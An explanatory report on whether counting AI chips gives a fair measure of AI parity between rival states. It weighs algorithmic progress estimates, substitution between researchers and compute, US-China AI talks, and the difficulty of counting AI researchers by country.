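# Researchers, data and know-how in measures of AI parity between rival states

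## Why agreements would count chips, and what that leaves out

Two rival states have AI parity when an agreement treats them as equal in AI capacity, under a measure that both accept. The obvious model is nuclear arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set common ceilings on missiles, bombers and, later, warheads. For AI, the usual proposal is to count the specialised chips that train and run AI models. These chips fill large buildings, use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories, so a rival has a fair chance of finding them and checking a declared number.

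AI capability depends on researchers, data and know-how as well as chips. Know-how here means the engineering skill and unpublished methods that a developer has built up. Two states with identical stocks of chips can therefore differ greatly in what they can build. Suppose each has enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations, but one has methods that reach any given level of capability with a third as many operations. A chip count would put the two at parity because it doesn't measure methods. With the same chips, the state with the better methods could train three models as capable as its rival's one, or a single model that its rival would need 3 × 10^26 operations to match. Researchers disagree about how large such gaps are in practice.

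### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one near the highest current level of capability, and frontier developers are the few organisations able to train one. They work in two main stages, and they experiment a great deal before the first stage and between the two.

The first stage is pretraining. A neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, reads text in small pieces called tokens and predicts each next token from those before it. After each batch of predictions the training algorithm nudges the parameters so that the tokens that really came next would have received a higher probability. Developers track the average error, or pretraining loss:

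L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model assigned to the correct one. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Loss tends to fall along a power law as compute, data and model size grow, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by roughly the same proportion. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that this regularity is a large part of why developers spend so heavily on chips.

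Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run. It equals the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the fraction of that speed the engineers actually achieve, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, needs about 145 days to perform 10^26 operations if the engineers achieve 40% of that speed, and about 116 days if they achieve 50%. Better engineering saves about a month with the same chips, so compute depends on know-how as well as hardware.

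The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the developer Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. It can add a lot of capability. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. A measure of pretraining alone would have rated the two models about equal.

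The stages also need different data. ARI's *The Weakest Link*, a policy paper that argues for US leadership in AI, estimates that pretraining takes trillions of raw tokens, fine-tuning (a shorter step in which the model learns to follow instructions) takes millions of curated examples, and reinforcement learning takes millions of task-and-solution pairs, or interactive practice environments. Much of the pretraining text comes from the open internet, but someone has to write or commission the practice tasks.

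Before committing a cluster to months of training, a developer does many smaller training runs to learn which network design, data mixture and training method work best. More chips allow more experiments, but people choose which to run and decide what the results mean. ARI distinguishes between research scientists, who think of new methods, research engineers, who build the software for testing them, and data-centre engineers, who keep thousands of chips working as one machine.

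### Buchanan's three inputs and the people behind them

The most widely used summary of all this comes from Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020): "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Data, algorithms and computing power make up the triad. Buchanan's example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text generator. Its engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes, devised an algorithm with around 175 billion learned parameters, and ran it for days on high-performance computers.

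The triad leaves out people, though they do the work in every part of that example. Sastry and colleagues therefore add "talent", the human capital that produces and combines the other three. They point to the Transformer, the 2017 network design on which later language models are based. Its inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had. Their advance was the idea, so an inventory of hardware taken that year would have shown nothing unusual.

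### Why chips are the easiest input to govern

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute a good point of control for governments. It is detectable, since a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before networking, storage and cooling, and sits in a facility that satellites can usually pick out. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut off other users, and a chip running one user's computation cannot run another's at the same time. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and engineers can measure their speed, memory and bandwidth. Its supply chain is also concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

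They also rated the other inputs on the same four properties.

| Input | Detectable? | Excludable? | Quantifiable? | Concentrated supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (compute) | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| People (talent) | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

These are expert judgements from early 2024, not measurements, but the reasons behind them mostly hold up.

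Researchers are partly visible, since they have employers, degrees and often publications. A state can exclude some of them, for instance by refusing visas, though privacy and freedom of association set limits that do not apply to hardware. Researchers score worst on quantifiability, because citation counts favour older researchers and vary between fields, and a headcount adds together jobs that contribute very different things. Leading researchers are concentrated in a few companies, but no single company supplies researchers to the world as TSMC supplies chips.

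A dataset is hard to detect because it gives off no heat and needs no building of its own. Its owner can keep it private, which is why its excludability is rated medium, but deleting the original does not undo a leak. Tokens are easy to count, but the count is less informative than it looks because a trillion tokens of web text and a million worked mathematics problems serve different purposes in training. Almost anyone can produce data, so there is no bottleneck to monitor.

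Know-how falls under two rows of the table, algorithms and talent. Some of it consists of algorithmic secrets, unpublished methods that someone could write down and pass on. These share the low detectability and excludability of algorithms generally. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. The rest is tacit know-how, skill that written instructions do not fully convey, which moves with the people who have it. The medium rating for the quantifiability of algorithms looks generous for the purposes of a treaty, because only a developer that has a new method can test how much compute it saves.

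Even invited outsiders struggle to report on know-how, and a rival government could expect to see less than they do. In autumn 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with unusually good access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers.

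The high rating for compute also leaves some questions about chips open. Some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial sites, and finding one does not reveal which models it trains. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, agree that physical chips are easier to control than data or algorithms. But they judge that states could not yet verify rules about the computations inside data centres, and think this would become possible after about five years of serious effort. Their plans also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that better algorithms may drastically increase what a given amount of compute can do.

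### What makes an input countable

A treaty needs more from a number than a domestic regulator does, because the party checking it is a rival. Five tests decide whether an input is countable for that purpose:

- *Agreed unit.* Both sides mean the same thing by "one".
- *Observability by a rival.* The other side can see the units, by satellite, inspection or some other channel that is hard to fake.
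- *Attribution.* Each unit belongs to one state and only one.
- *Comparability.* Units are alike, or the parties have an exchange rate for unlike ones.
- *Stability.* The unit keeps roughly the same meaning for as long as the treaty runs.

Chips pass the first test easily and the second reasonably well. Attribution is harder, since a company in one country can rent chips in another over the internet. Comparability also takes work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every workload in hours of chip time. Their example logs include chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which the auditor must convert to a common scale. They concede that the basic version of their scheme would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they expect extra auditing to hold the error to about 6%.

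Chips do worst on the test of stability. Sastry and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar doubles every two to two and a half years, so by the end of a ten-year treaty the same spending would buy 16 to 32 times as many operations. A ceiling written in operations rather than dollars or chips removes that problem, but it doesn't account for algorithmic progress, which changes how much each operation can achieve.

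Researchers, data and know-how are harder to count than chips. If a researcher was born in Wuhan, trained in Toronto and works in London for a Californian company, it is not obvious which country's total should include them. Both countries can hold identical copies of a dataset. It is hard to say what unit would measure know-how.

Measuring an input, declaring it to a rival and holding it under a limit are separate tests, and an input often passes one but not another. A developer can count every token of its own training data, for example, but outsiders can't. Declaring an input can also help competitors. When OpenAI published its pretraining losses in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI judged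 the disclosure worthwhile, but a loss figure shows only how well the methods work. Declaring the methods themselves, in enough detail for a rival to check, would give the rival those methods.

A government might be willing to declare how many researchers its laboratories employ but have no lawful or sensible way to cap the number, which is one reason some proposals would ban kinds of research instead. A cap on one input also pushes effort towards the others. Pachocki had suggested that developers pace themselves by agreed limits on pretraining loss. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic replied that such a limit would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and time to look for better ways to train. A ceiling on chips would give states much the same incentive to put more effort into researchers, data and know-how.

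### Where talks between the United States and China stand

Governments are not yet negotiating any of this, as far as their public statements show. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese statement used "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not drift towards global governance (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue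 and incident channel*).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover the alert channel and the sharing of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Press accounts of the summit do not describe a separate session of the dialogue, and it is unclear whether officials have held one.

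None of these statements includes equal ceilings on inputs, and US chip policy goes against the idea. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. He also said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy, because it is trying to build its own supply. Chips are convenient to count because their supply chain is concentrated, but if China succeeds, it will be less concentrated by the time anyone negotiates over them.

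## How much of AI progress comes from inputs other than chips

Better methods and data have probably contributed about as much to AI progress as extra compute, and since 2024 they may have contributed more. Counting only chips is therefore probably not a fair way to compare what two states can build. The contributions are hard to separate, because developers need chips to discover better methods, and some of the best methods only help much in large training runs.

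Most of the research measures how fast methods improve over time, but parity depends on how far apart two states' methods are on a given date. If both states improve sixfold a year and neither is behind, counting chips is still a fair way to compare them. Fast progress matters to a treaty because it increases the disadvantage of any lag.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the fall in training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. It includes improvements in network design, training recipes and often the choice of data, since all of these change how much capability a developer gets from each operation.

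New models usually have both more compute and better methods, which is the main obstacle to working out from their scores how much each contributed. In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used a statistical analysis of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 to separate the two. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance fell about threefold a year. This was the standard figure for some time, but it covers only pretraining, and its data end before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

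Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, included later stages of training. They took 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, and used them to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Then they related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the methods. A model with a higher b reaches the same capability with less compute. To find k, the researchers needed models that differ in compute but share a recipe. They had enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models, which gave an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, they could work out b for the other models. Among the most capable ones it rose by about 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving in compute was

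e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families imply fivefold and fourfold savings a year. Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold savings, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. Their full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Their central estimate rises to about 9 when they track the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

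The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. Ho and colleagues calculate that better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year with compute held constant, which is a little over half of the progress. But their range for methods is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the share could be anything from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

A later change in the trend also suggests that better methods contribute to progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the group's capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. This roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning. But developers also put more chips into reinforcement learning, so the timing can't show how much of the speedup came from methods and how much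 from chips.

### Why catching up looks faster

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate at the end of 2025. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly other developers can reproduce a capability once someone has reached it. For each of a series of scores on a combined benchmark index, the paper lists the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model and fits a line through them. For models from 2023 to 2025, the weighted average of the slopes implies that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of about 60 a year, while the median implies a factor of 16.

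Followers have advantages that leaders lack. They know the capability is possible, can often read about some of the methods, and can train on the leader's outputs (distillation). Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate, while the MIRI estimate includes them.

Critics objected that a few inefficient models drive the MIRI result. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 used a great deal of compute for what they could do, so the next efficient model at the same level makes methods seem to have improved sharply. When the author reran the numbers without those two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the objection explains only part of the result.

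The variation between capability levels is a better reason for caution. The training compute needed fell by an estimated factor of about 2 a year at one level and about 30,000 at another. Developers of newer models have also had more chance to train for the particular benchmarks, and reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. For the following year, the author expected a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

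| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute needed per year | How it separates methods from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3 times | Statistical model of hundreds of language models |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models, all training stages | About 6 times (range 1 to 50) | Slope k from three Llama families |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models with the best methods | About 9 times (range 3 to 40) | Same slope |
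| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Followers reaching known capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | Compares models with the same score |

The first three rows better indicate how fast a leader's methods improve. The last row is closer to the position of a trailing state that can use the leader's published models. If the leader keeps its best models in its own laboratories, the trailing state loses some of that help, and the 16-to-60 range is probably too optimistic for it.

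### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Outside estimates depend on guesses about how much compute developers used. Anthropic released some of its own figures on 4 December 2026. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. 机器之心's detailed Chinese-language account, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that Kaplan also judged that a developer with no limits on its internal research might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

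California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use 10^26 operations as a central threshold for their duties on frontier developers. A treaty that copied that threshold would have missed most of the year's Claude models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their data. If he is right, there are real gaps in methods even between companies that hire from the same pool of people.

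backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, and noted that the operation counts include reinforcement learning. But the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. The disclosure therefore doesn't establish that the best models can be trained with little compute.

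Kaplan's other evidence comes from several pairs of models with nearly equal pretraining loss, including GPT-4o and o3. The scores below are on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
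| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so its losses are not comparable with Anthropic's. Within each company, though, models' scores differ in ways that loss does not explain. The three Claude models have the same loss, but their scores differ by more than ten points. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

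These cases can't settle how much chips matter, because reinforcement learning also uses chips and the table does not separate better methods from extra compute after pretraining. The operation counts are more informative about this because they cover both pretraining and the training that follows.

Measures of progress can also disagree with each other. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Jiqizhixin (机器之心) reports that the capabilities index did not speed up nearly as much. An outsider can't tell from the loss curve alone whether chips, data or methods caused the change.

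### Why some methods need a lot of compute

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from experiments with the methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the 2024 study's estimate, which amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They replaced components of a small modern Transformer with their older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss after each swap.

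Most components gave less than a twofold gain, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the older network design that the Transformer replaced, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested inventions, the total gain that could be explained at small scale was less than 100-fold.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's lead grows with compute. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 2017 compute levels, the advantage is about 77-fold.

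A second improvement, known as Chinchilla scaling, behaves in a similar way. In 2022 researchers corrected the usual balance between model size and the amount of training data. The old balance did little harm in small training runs but more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a total gain of about 3,360-fold by 2023. The move to Transformers contributed 352-fold and the new balance 3.7-fold. Together they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

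The study concludes that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with less. But the largest model in its experiments had 29 million parameters, so the results for big training runs are long extrapolations. The study also stops at 2023 and doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where Kaplan's examples show large gains.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how an algorithm's savings can grow with scale. A design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Suppose only one of two rivals knows this design. Its secret is worth almost nothing if runs are capped at 10^20 operations, but as much as a fourfold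 increase in compute if they are capped at 10^25. A low ceiling would therefore shrink advantages of this kind without anyone having to find or count them.

Scale also distorts the historical estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay revised in February 2026, describes a hypothetical case in which developers adopt the Transformer in 2018 and then change only the size of their models. Because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, the usual statistics would show continuing algorithmic progress even though nobody had invented anything. The essay estimates that improvements in the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer, probably total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

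Davidson thinks the distortion is small when a developer compares its methods every few months, because compute grows little between comparisons. That makes averages over long historical periods more suspect than averages over short recent ones.

In any case, the sceptical essay doesn't give chips credit for everything else. It attributes much of the remaining improvement to data and engineering, which a chip count would also miss. Its best example is nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while nanochat costs $73, a fall of about 600 times. The essay offers a possible breakdown:

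- 6 times from cheaper hardware
- 5 times from better learning algorithms
- 2.5 times from engineering that makes better use of a given set of chips
- 8 times from better data

These factors are the author's guesses. If they are about right, hardware accounts for a little over a quarter of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and data for about a third.

The essay also warns against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a developer buys more chips, and the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so its engineers achieve only 40% of its peak speed, down from 60% before the purchase. They then raise the share back to 60%. Someone comparing the developer's models over time should attribute the whole gain to the extra chips, since the share ended where it began. In a comparison between two states, though, the engineers' work counts, because it changes how much computing each state gets from the same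 chips.

### How much research depends on chips

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with his point about small training runs, because a developer uses most of its research chips outside those runs, for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Most of that went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

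A single run of 10^26 operations on H100 chips uses about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $140 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent in that quarter. A count of all chips would cover most of the remaining spending, which a cap on the size of single runs would not limit.

Research chips may even explain gains that seem to come from better researchers. METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that this extra compute accounts for part of the acceleration. Allowing for this compute brings AI's share below 50%. His model treats software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 ×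 compute^0.45. The exponents are assumptions, though he says his conclusion doesn't depend on this exact equation.

### Can researchers replace chips?

Tadepalli's equation is one case of a more general formula that economists use for production with two inputs:

R = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), where s = 1/(1 − r)

R is research output, K is the compute available for research and L is research labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When s is above 1, a laboratory that is short of chips can make up for much of the shortage with more or better researchers. When s is below 1, the scarcer input limits the whole laboratory's output. When s is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), which has the same form as Tadepalli's equation.

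Inputs other than chips could plausibly account for a large or a small share of AI progress. Good researchers can get more out of each experiment by choosing it carefully or by testing ideas in small models first. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so someone eventually has to pay for a large test.

Take two states with equal compute, K = 1, and equal weights, a = 0.5. State A has ten units of research labour and state B has one. State B's output is 1 for any value of s. If s = 2, then r = 0.5, and state A's output is

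(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.3

If s = 0.5, then r = −1, and state A's output is

1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 1.8

The same tenfold gap in labour makes state A more than four times as productive in one case and less than twice as productive in the other. With s = 0.5, state A's output would never exceed 2 however many researchers it hired, because it would not have enough chips to test their ideas.

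The result also depends on how many chips both states have. Repeating the calculation with a tenth as much compute for each side, and then with ten times as much, gives these ratios of A's output to B's:

| Compute of each state | s = 2 | s = 1 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0.1 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| K = 1 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| K = 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

Lowering an equal ceiling on chips can therefore either increase or reduce state A's advantage. If researchers can easily replace chips, a low ceiling increases it, because researchers are most of what either side has left. If they can't (a low s), a low ceiling hurts state A more, because most of its researchers have no chips to run their experiments on. When s is low but chips are plentiful, researchers are the bottleneck, and state A gets more than half of the full tenfold benefit.

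A low s also limits what a state can do with chips alone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves that when s is below 1 and some research tasks still need people, the amount of human labour caps research capacity, however much compute a laboratory adds, including compute used to run AI systems as researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that K is several inputs. A laboratory may have enough compute for training but too little for experiments, and it can also run short of data.

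### Conflicting estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure s from the behaviour of real companies. They collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with one observation per company per year and 27 in all. The idea is that a company which can easily swap researchers for chips will do so when chips become cheaper relative to wages. The strength of that response gives the elasticity:

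ln(K/L) = s × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers was 2.58, which would make them good substitutes. The second was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The margins of error around the two estimates don't overlap, so the disagreement comes from the choice of model, not chance.

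In the first version, the input is raw compute. Its price per operation fell steeply relative to wages over the decade, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research costs rose. Buyers do this when the cheaper input is a good substitute for the more expensive one.

In the second version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as these experiments became more expensive, so they presumably can't do without them.

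The data are thin for both versions. The headcounts mix researchers with operations staff. For many of the years, the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was using. The weakest figure is the one for research compute. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong.

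They don't choose between the two models. The first has better data behind it, but if it were right, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer, and it changed it completely. In the example of the two states with K = 1, an elasticity of 2.58 gives state A a 4.6-fold advantage and an elasticity of zero gives it none. Tadepalli's value of 1 falls between them and looks like a reasonable working assumption, but nobody has measured the elasticity well enough to write a value into a treaty.

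### When a chips-only count misleads

The error in a chips-only count depends first on which chips it includes. A limit on the largest training run is the worst version. It leaves out the compute used for experiments, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer with good methods can do frontier work below a threshold that legislators set only recently. A count of a state's total stock of chips is much better because it includes the chips used to develop new methods.

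If two states have the same number of chips, the error in treating them as equal depends on how far one lags behind the other in methods. If methods improve sixfold a year, a state six months behind needs about 2.4 times as much compute as the leader to match it, and a state a year behind needs six times as much. If methods improve threefold a year, the figures are 1.7 and 3. An equal chip count would be badly misleading with a year's lag at the faster rate, but only mildly misleading with a lag of a month or two.

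Leading developers have sometimes had models of similar capability. When Ho and colleagues compared public models in late 2025, the top ten were within about 0.2 units of capability, or roughly four months of progress at the average rate. They included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Rival states might be further apart, especially if their researchers stop reading one another's papers and each side keeps its best models private. Followers would then also catch up more slowly, because they would lose the help they get from those papers and models.

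Two states that start out equal can become unequal under a long agreement, even if both keep declaring the same number of chips. If one improves its methods sixfold a year and the other fourfold, the first has a 3.4-fold advantage after three years. Renegotiating the ceiling every year would leave less time for such a gap to grow, provided the parties could detect it.

Negotiators would therefore want to know how each state's research workforce compares with its chips. If the two workforces are similar, the uncertainty about s hardly matters, because the formula gives both states similar output whatever the value of s. If one workforce is ten times the size of the other, the advantage could be anywhere from negligible to sevenfold in the examples above, and the parties couldn't be sure whether a lower ceiling would shrink it. The formula treats L as a single number, but no state has yet produced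 a figure for it that a rival would accept.

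## Counting AI researchers and assigning them to a country

Estimates of the number of AI researchers in the world range from a few thousand to tens of millions, and published counts differ on whether the United States or China has more. Most of the disagreement comes from how people decide who qualifies, which source of names to use (conference papers, online profiles, degrees or payrolls) and how to assign each person to a country. Any of these choices can change a country's total severalfold, and some change which country has more researchers.

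### Who qualifies as an AI researcher

The widest range of estimates comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI. To estimate how many people inspectors would have to track, they started with the names that developers list on their own models. OpenAI credited 470 people for GPT-5, Google 1,135 for Gemini 1.5 and Meta 559 for Llama 3. Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek credited 199 for DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba 177 for Qwen3 and Moonshot 168 for Kimi K2. The six lists total 2,708 names. Anthropic and xAI publish too little to include, so the draft rounds up to about 5,000 technical staff at all the top AI companies.

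Scher and colleagues also report a common belief that only a few hundred of these people are critical. Their evidence is thin. In a 2025 interview David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab, guessed that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget to develop a frontier model.

Looser definitions include far more people. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Chip companies such as TSMC, Nvidia and Huawei employ around a million, though their core technical staff are probably a small share of them. Millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, judging by the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the 4.8 million people who have taken one popular online course. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of the people relevant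 to frontier development.

All of these figures could be right, because they answer different questions. A negotiator would need different ones for different jobs:

| Population | Rough size worldwide | Where the number would matter |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier models | Hundreds | Judging whether a state could staff another frontier project |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | Comparing current capacity to build frontier models |
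| Attendees at top AI conferences | 70,000 | Finding people whom a secret project might recruit |
| Employees of AI chip companies | 1 million | Controls on designing and making chips |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions to tens of millions | Estimating how widely an economy can put AI to use |

Job titles are a poor guide to who belongs in which row. Interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025), a study by a European think tank, gives the example of a software engineer who spends 80% of her time on machine learning while a colleague with the same title does only conventional programming. Interface tried to get round this by reading whole career profiles. From a commercial database of 659 million people it picked out an AI talent pool of about 1.6 million, then had a language model sort 1,000 profiles from each of 31 countries into three categories:

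- *Category 0:* people with an interest in AI whose work or studies are not technical.
- *Category 1:* software developers and data scientists who use basic methods such as linear regression.
- *Category 2:* people who develop, apply or research deep learning, the family of methods behind current AI models.

South Korea had the highest share of deep-learning specialists (Category 2), at 27%, followed by Israel at 23% and Japan at 20%. Counting only these specialists would therefore exclude at least 73% of the pool in every country Interface studied.

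The sorting is also rough. The language model agreed with human judgement on 80 of 100 test profiles. If, for simplicity, there were only two categories and the model mislabelled one person in five in each, a country where 10% are really specialists would appear to have 26%, made up of 8 points from correctly labelled specialists and 18 from mislabelled non-specialists. A country with twice the true share would appear to have 32%, so an error rate that is respectable for research would hide most of a twofold difference between two states.

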